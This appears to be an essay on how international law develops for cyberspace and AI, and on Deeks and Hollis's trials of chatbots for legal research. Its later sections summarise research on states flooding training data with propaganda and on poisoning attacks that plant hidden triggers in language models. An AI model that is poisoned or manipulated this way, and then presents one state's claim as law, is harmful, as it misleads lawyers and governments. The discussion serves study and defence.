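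The attackers were affiliated with two Russian-speaking criminal groups, so the rules on what states may do to each other would help Costa Rica only if it could tie a government to the attackers. Costa Rica's statement offers an alternative, due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state's rights. Costa Rica adds that a state must keep a reasonable watch over its networks. The United States supports due diligence online only as a voluntary norm.

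Carpenter and Hollis don't decide whether national statements like this one interpret the existing law or supply new *opinio juris* that changes it. If the statements can change the law, three dozen governments are shaping rules for about 190, and the ones with the lawyers to write a statement have the most influence.

### The Oxford Process

Like governments, the Oxford Process writes such texts, and has done so since 2020. Hollis helps to convene it. It usually gathers international lawyers for a workshop on a single problem, then publishes a statement of how existing law applies to it. His CV from Temple University lists five statements. The first, on cyber operations against health care, followed a workshop in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, and appeared that same month. The others covered vaccine research (August 2020), foreign interference in elections (October 2020), information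 operations (June 2021) and ransomware (October 2021). The convenors published them on legal blogs within about three months of the workshops. Workshops on IT supply chains and countermeasures did not lead to numbered statements of their own.

The lawyers considered one kind of target or operation at a time, so they could reach definite conclusions without first settling what sovereignty means online. The statements bind nobody, and their influence depends on whether governments use them. There is some evidence that governments do. Carpenter and Hollis note that Costa Rica drew on academic projects including the Oxford Process, although Hollis is not a neutral source because he was a convenor.

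The process later turned to AI. In September 2025 Hollis co-organised a meeting on the responsible military use of AI at American University in Washington. In February 2026 he co-organised and moderated another at Oxford, "Building Bridges: The Application of International Law to New Technologies". His CV lists both meetings but no statement from either. By July 2026 the process had returned to cyberspace with a meeting on threats to critical infrastructure.

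### Would AI follow the same path?

None of the publications on Hollis's CV is devoted to this question. He presented and moderated at a panel on "AI and International Humanitarian Law: Emerging Norms" in October 2025, but the title doesn't show what he argued. His most relevant published reasoning is in the 2016 article, where he and Finnemore reject the idea that cyberspace is too unusual for ordinary norm-building. They

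 argue that other problems share its features, since epidemics also change quickly, carbon emissions are everywhere just as computers are, and terrorists and the states that sponsor them hide as hackers do. If lessons from landmines and public health apply to cyberspace, we can reasonably expect lessons from cyberspace to apply to AI. Those lessons would be about how norms for AI develop, and states may still fail to agree on good ones.

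In *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023), Ashley Deeks, Hollis's co-author on language models, expects rules for national security AI to develop like those for hostile cyber operations. She calls approaches built on nuclear arms control "deeply flawed" and thinks global agreement on acceptable uses will be very difficult without an international crisis. She expects close allies to talk to each other, with most of the work happening inside individual states. She also expects governments to build tools that suit their own values and to use espionage, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions against rivals who misuse theirs.

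Cyberspace is a slightly awkward precedent for this forecast. In 2021 all UN member states endorsed a framework for responsible behaviour online, based on norms that an expert group had written in 2015. But CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that agreement on norms has not been enough by itself. So global agreement was possible as long as it was voluntary and fairly general. Deeks's forecast is more plausible if she means that states won't agree on specific limits that they expect to be held to.

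Attribution looks harder for AI than for hacking. The victim of a hack can search its own network for traces. But many proposed norms for AI concern how a government reached a decision, such as whether a human approved a strike, and the victim may find no trace of that. This weakens the mechanism in *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, because a state can't accuse another of conduct it never detects.

Private control is a more familiar problem. Companies own most of the networks in cyberspace, but Finnemore and Hollis reply that states routinely regulate private shipping and trade. Their reply applies only partly to AI companies. A government can inspect or license a company on its territory, but other governments have to rely on that government to do so. For example, OpenAI itself reported the Medicare breach to the Australian government. On Costa Rica's view of due diligence, Australia could ask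 whether the United States had kept a reasonable watch, but the United States considers due diligence a voluntary norm.

The nuclear comparison is strongest on verification. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects facilities to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Training the largest models takes big data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than malware. But software is harder to track than uranium because anyone can copy it, and once a model exists, an army can use it out of sight. The two proposals therefore conflict less than they first appear to, because the nuclear model may suit limits on building powerful systems, while Deeks's cyber model suits rules on how security agencies use them.

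José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue for a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad goals and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations to later agreements. This would address a standard complaint, that treaties are too slow to amend, though Finnemore and Hollis acknowledge that environmental treaties often have adjustment mechanisms built in. Rivals would still have to agree on the first text. The Council of Europe has produced a framework convention on AI, but its members reached agreement partly by leaving out national defence.

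So far, events fit Deeks's forecast better than either alternative, at least for military uses. The clearest understanding between rivals, the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, involved two states and was apparently only a political commitment. Newer efforts also resemble what happened in cyberspace. States have held exchanges on military AI at the UN. A commission linked to REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, published a report in September 2025. Michael Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, and Sean Watts lead an expert manual on AI in warfare. Such talks, reports and manuals can help build norms in the way Finnemore and Hollis describe, but they don't bind states.

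The UN exchanges show that governments still want a global forum as well as small groups. Deeks's emphasis on allies and domestic rules might lead readers to underestimate this. It is less clear what a global forum can achieve, since years of talks on autonomous weapons have still produced no binding instrument.

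## Could language models change what international law says?

Nobody enacts customary law, so lawyers look for it in what states do and say, and the tools they search with can affect what they find. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis consider what happens when the tool is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on huge amounts of text that generates text in reply to a prompt. The article is mostly about how a technology might alter the law, whereas Hollis's earlier work on autonomous weapons was about how the law should govern a technology.

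Deeks and Hollis expect international lawyers to use LLMs in five ways:

- identifying customary rules, using material from far more countries than a person could read;
- interpreting existing law, such as the word "accident" in the Warsaw Convention on air travel;
- drafting treaties and preparing negotiating arguments;
- collecting states' reactions to a particular act, such as the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani;
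- condensing large files for courts and treaty bodies.

They informally tried the first and third uses. They put questions to chatbots, challenged the answers, followed up some of the sources and used their own expertise to judge the results. They didn't score the answers against a benchmark or have a human researcher do the same tasks for comparison. They published the conversations so others can check their judgments, and they accept that the trials establish nothing definitive.

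### Asking chatbots about custom

Deeks and Hollis put their questions about customary international law to ChatGPT and Meta AI. Both correctly answered that custom bans torture. Asked about Nigeria, ChatGPT found the country's 2017 Anti-Torture Act as well as complaints about poor enforcement. It did less well on China, offering two cases as examples of courts enforcing the ban. The courts may have overturned the convictions in those cases mainly because someone else had confessed.

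Both chatbots were also right that custom does not forbid the death penalty. Deeks and Hollis then suggested treating the states that still use it as "persistent objectors", meaning states that escape a new rule because they consistently opposed it while it was forming. ChatGPT rejected the suggestion and explained that a few states objecting to a rule is different from widespread disagreement about whether the rule exists. But it also suggested that abolition by about 75–80% of states would strengthen the case for a ban, although no legal rule sets a percentage.

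International law allows a territorial sea of up to twelve nautical miles, and both chatbots rejected the idea that custom sets the limit at fifteen. But ChatGPT listed Australia among the objectors to Peru's claim to 200 miles. The sources it gave covered only Australia's own twelve-mile territorial sea, and it withdrew the statement when questioned further.

A harder question concerned reservations, the statements by which a state joins a treaty but excludes or changes part of it. If a reservation is inadmissible, the state might drop out of the treaty or remain bound as though it had never made the reservation. ChatGPT leaned towards the second view, which the UN Human Rights Committee supports and some states reject. It also confused that view with another, under which only the disputed provision stops applying between the reserving state and the objecting one.

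The sourcing was worst on state responsibility. ChatGPT correctly said that a state is responsible for non-state actors that it instructs, directs or controls, and it described the two competing tests of control. It then listed ten countries of the Global South that supported the rule. When Deeks and Hollis asked for sources, it cited one report for all ten, by a human rights centre at the University of Pretoria, on the equality of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa. The report uses the phrase "effective control" once and contains no evidence of the ten governments' views. Another citation was to an African Union meeting on Boko Haram, whose record mentions neither control nor state responsibility. Meta AI made similar mistakes. It also turned Nicaragua's 1986 case against the United States at the International Court of Justice into a fictitious 2001 US Supreme Court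 case.

Asking all these questions took less than forty minutes and produced more than forty pages of answers. That time doesn't include checking the answers, which revealed the false citations. Deeks and Hollis recommend treating ChatGPT's work as a professor treats a student researcher's, as a good starting point that needs verification. This comparison overrates ChatGPT, because students have usually opened the reports they cite.

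Finally, they asked ChatGPT how it decided whether a rule was custom. It described the textbook method of looking for general state practice and then for *opinio juris*. When they asked in a separate conversation how it worked technically, it answered that it predicts the most likely sequence of words from patterns in its training data. The second answer is closer to the truth, but ChatGPT generated both in the same way, so neither is good evidence of how it works. Deeks and Hollis conclude that an LLM simulates a legal analysis without reviewing the evidence. They add that critics have long said the same of judges and scholars.

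They had hoped that LLMs would "democratize" custom by drawing on states that lawyers usually ignore. The chatbots they tested did well on rules that textbooks discuss at length but were unreliable on the positions of individual governments in the Global South, where help would have been most useful.

### Drafting treaties

For the drafting trial, Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for a treaty on AI in nuclear command and control that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could sign. ChatGPT's draft, the more detailed one, would ban states from using AI to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons and from building AI into any part of the command and control infrastructure. As exceptions, AI could do administrative, logistical and analytical work, advise human decision-makers within limits, and support early warning systems if they were decoupled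 from command and control. To verify compliance, the draft called for a mechanism under UN auspices, annual transparency reports and inspections by independent experts.

Deeks and Hollis call this a "very credible first draft", and it is credible as a list of what such a treaty must cover, but the exceptions deserve more suspicion. A leader with a few minutes to decide might depend almost entirely on an AI warning and an AI recommendation, even if a human formally gave the order. Inspectors would also need access to some of governments' most secret systems.

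ChatGPT also produced eight arguments for persuading China to join. One was that AI increases the risk of miscalculation, which should worry a country that values strategic stability and has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Another was that AI makes nuclear systems more vulnerable to cyberattack. To convince China that the United States would not cheat, ChatGPT suggested accepting some independent scrutiny, holding technical workshops, passing a domestic law and pointing to the American record of complying with arms control treaties. Deeks and Hollis admit that they wouldn't have thought of some of these ideas. The American record may not persuade China, since the United States withdrew from major arms control treaties in 2002 and 2019, even though withdrawal is not a breach.

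Deeks and Hollis then asked for an extradition treaty between the United States and China, which have none. Most of the draft was standard, but two grounds for refusing extradition were unusual in American practice. One covered the death penalty, and the other covered requests meant to punish people for their race, religion, nationality, gender or political opinion. They think both would be sensible for the United States. They suggest that the second came either from the UN's model treaty or from training data full of American concerns about Chinese prosecutions. If it came from the training data, a Chinese diplomat using the same tool might start from a draft that already favoured the United States.

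A language model produced a first draft in fifteen seconds, while Deeks and Hollis would have needed several days. This speed could help small delegations most. But drafting isn't the main obstacle to a nuclear treaty. Biden and Xi stated the central point in one sentence, and the hard part was getting China to accept it.

### From assistant to corruptor

Deeks and Hollis conclude that LLMs will play four roles. As a collaborator, an LLM summarises rules and produces first attempts, at about the level of a junior associate. As a confounder, it sends lawyers after sources that are irrelevant or don't exist, and this becomes more likely as the questions become more precise. As a creator, it suggests treaty language and negotiating ideas. As a corruptor, it changes what people believe the law to be. They consider this last possibility the most important, and their argument for it has four steps:

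1. An LLM's answers depend more on how much text supports a view than on who wrote the text.
2. Lawyers come to trust the answers and stop checking them.
3. The answers become what people expect the law to be, even where traditional research would give a different result.
4. States notice this and flood the internet with text that supports the answers they want.

The case studies give some support to the first step, since the chatbots produced plausible text whether or not they had evidence for it. Deeks and Hollis suggest that answers about human rights may already favour campaign groups and scholars over governments, whose views matter more in law but get less publicity, though they call this a supposition that they lack the data to prove. For the second step they rely on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. They cite a 1999 psychology study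 and include themselves among those at risk. They did not test how lawyers use the answers, and the last two steps are predictions.

The third step needs a further legal argument. A chatbot's answer is neither state practice nor *opinio juris*, so it can't create custom by itself. It could do so indirectly if government lawyers relied on it when writing their country's official position, because that position counts as evidence of *opinio juris*. Governments that have stayed silent on cyberspace because they lack lawyers would have the most reason to rely on a chatbot. An error that many of them copied could then become customary law in the usual way.

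### Newer models and old habits

The version of ChatGPT in these trials had training data up to July 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, so its invented sources are poor evidence of what current models do. Newer legal tests don't resolve the question, because many concern national law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) covers 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but without internet access, whereas a lawyer would normally let a model search. *GPBam* (2026) takes account of retrieval, but for exams in German public law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) is closer to international law but is presented as a pilot. A good test for customary law would be to have a model find many governments' views on a disputed rule, and then to check every citation.

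Interpretation, the second of the five uses, has attracted more criticism. Some American judges and scholars have asked LLMs what ordinary people understand by a legal term, reasoning that the models were trained on a great deal of everyday language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested that reasoning in controlled experiments and found that the models' answers were not robust enough to support it. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein also criticise the practice in *Generative Misinterpretation*.

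Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) reviews incidents in which lawyers relied on precedents that a model had made up, which is evidence that some lawyers trust LLMs too much. Such incidents become public only when somebody checks, so they don't show how common this overreliance is. Deeks and Hollis's argument also depends on a different kind of error, a real source that slightly overstates a rule, which is more likely to go unnoticed than a made-up case, which is fairly easy to catch.

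### Does more text change the answers?

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the first step more directly, though on politics rather than law. The researchers searched the Chinese part of an open collection of training text and found 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the total, that shared long passages with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They then gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese news and web text moved the answers in the same direction, but less.

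Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their own borders. When queried in those languages, commercial models described governments more favourably where media freedom was lower. That result is only a correlation, and the training experiment used a small model, but together they make the first step much more plausible than it was when Deeks and Hollis wrote. The original audits used older models, so the researchers repeated three of their six studies on the newest ones and got the same results. They believe the influence has so far been unintentional, but warn that states now have a reason to exploit it.

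Letting models search the web should reduce invented citations, but it gives states another way to influence the answers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, a question close to international law. When the researchers supplied articles from one claimant's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments aim at foreigners. Supplying articles from all the claimants made the answers more consistent across languages but less accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia. The models date from 2024, and the researchers say the experiment needs repeating on newer ones.

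The language of the question also affects which sources AI systems cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that 16.7% of citations went to state-controlled media when users asked in a country's own language, compared with 6.0% in English. In the web text that Li and colleagues examined, state media supplied less than 1% of English pages but 17.8% of Uyghur ones. These findings complicate using LLMs to recover the practice of neglected states.

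For custom, however, official text is evidence as well as potential contamination, because lawyers need governments' statements about the law to establish *opinio juris*. The harm comes when a model presents one state's claim as the general rule, or repeats it without showing where it came from.

### Can a state do it on purpose?

The best-known attempt at deliberate flooding is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

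Text in the archive does not necessarily get into a model. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, by giving it the first sentence of an article and seeing whether it completed the rest. Llama reproduced an article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. The archive's software couldn't read a Chinese-linked network's ordinary articles because of how they loaded their text. It could read the press releases on the network's sites, and Llama reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word. Most of the Pravda material is too recent for this test, so its effect on current models remains unproven.

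Chatbots can also cite propaganda without anyone having manipulated them. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that researchers found mainstream models citing Russian propaganda this July. But Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence in their small audit that deliberate flooding caused such citations. They think chatbots cite these sites when little reliable material exists on a topic. That is a concern for international law, where many technical questions have only a handful of good sources. A state might find it easier to influence what chatbots say about an obscure rule on treaty reservations than about the ban on torture.

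An attacker may not need a large share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of documents needed to plant a hidden trigger hardly grows with the size of the model. But changing how a model generally describes a legal rule is a different task and may take far more text.

Developers can guard against propaganda by filtering their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers screened its data for Russian state propaganda. But a filter that removes a government's propaganda may also remove its legal positions, which would make the model less useful for legal research.

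### Giving the model the evidence

The legal scholar Tamar Megiddo is more hopeful about AI and custom. Her *Knowledge Production, Big Data and Data-Driven Customary International Law* (2021) explored using large datasets to identify custom. In *From Scarcity to Abundance*, a 2025 manuscript that Deeks and Hollis discuss, she argues that lawyers used to have too little data on state practice and *opinio juris*, and may now have plenty. Computers that can process this data could ease some of the oldest problems with custom, including lawyers' habit of generalising from a few well-documented states.

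Megiddo also ran two preliminary experiments, applying LLMs to existing datasets. One examined whether a military occupation can become unlawful, and the other whether custom already requires states to prevent cross-border harm from greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike when someone asks a chatbot what the law is, the researcher chooses the evidence, so anyone can check the model's conclusions against it, and text planted elsewhere on the web has less influence.

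Some governments publish far more than others, and a dataset will reproduce that imbalance unless its makers correct for it. Deeks and Hollis suggest that an international institution could build a model for international law that balances primary and secondary sources. They warn that states could influence even a model limited to UN documents by filing more documents or writing them with the model in mind. Weighting each state equally would make filing more documents less useful, but someone would still have to decide which documents express a state's legal view.
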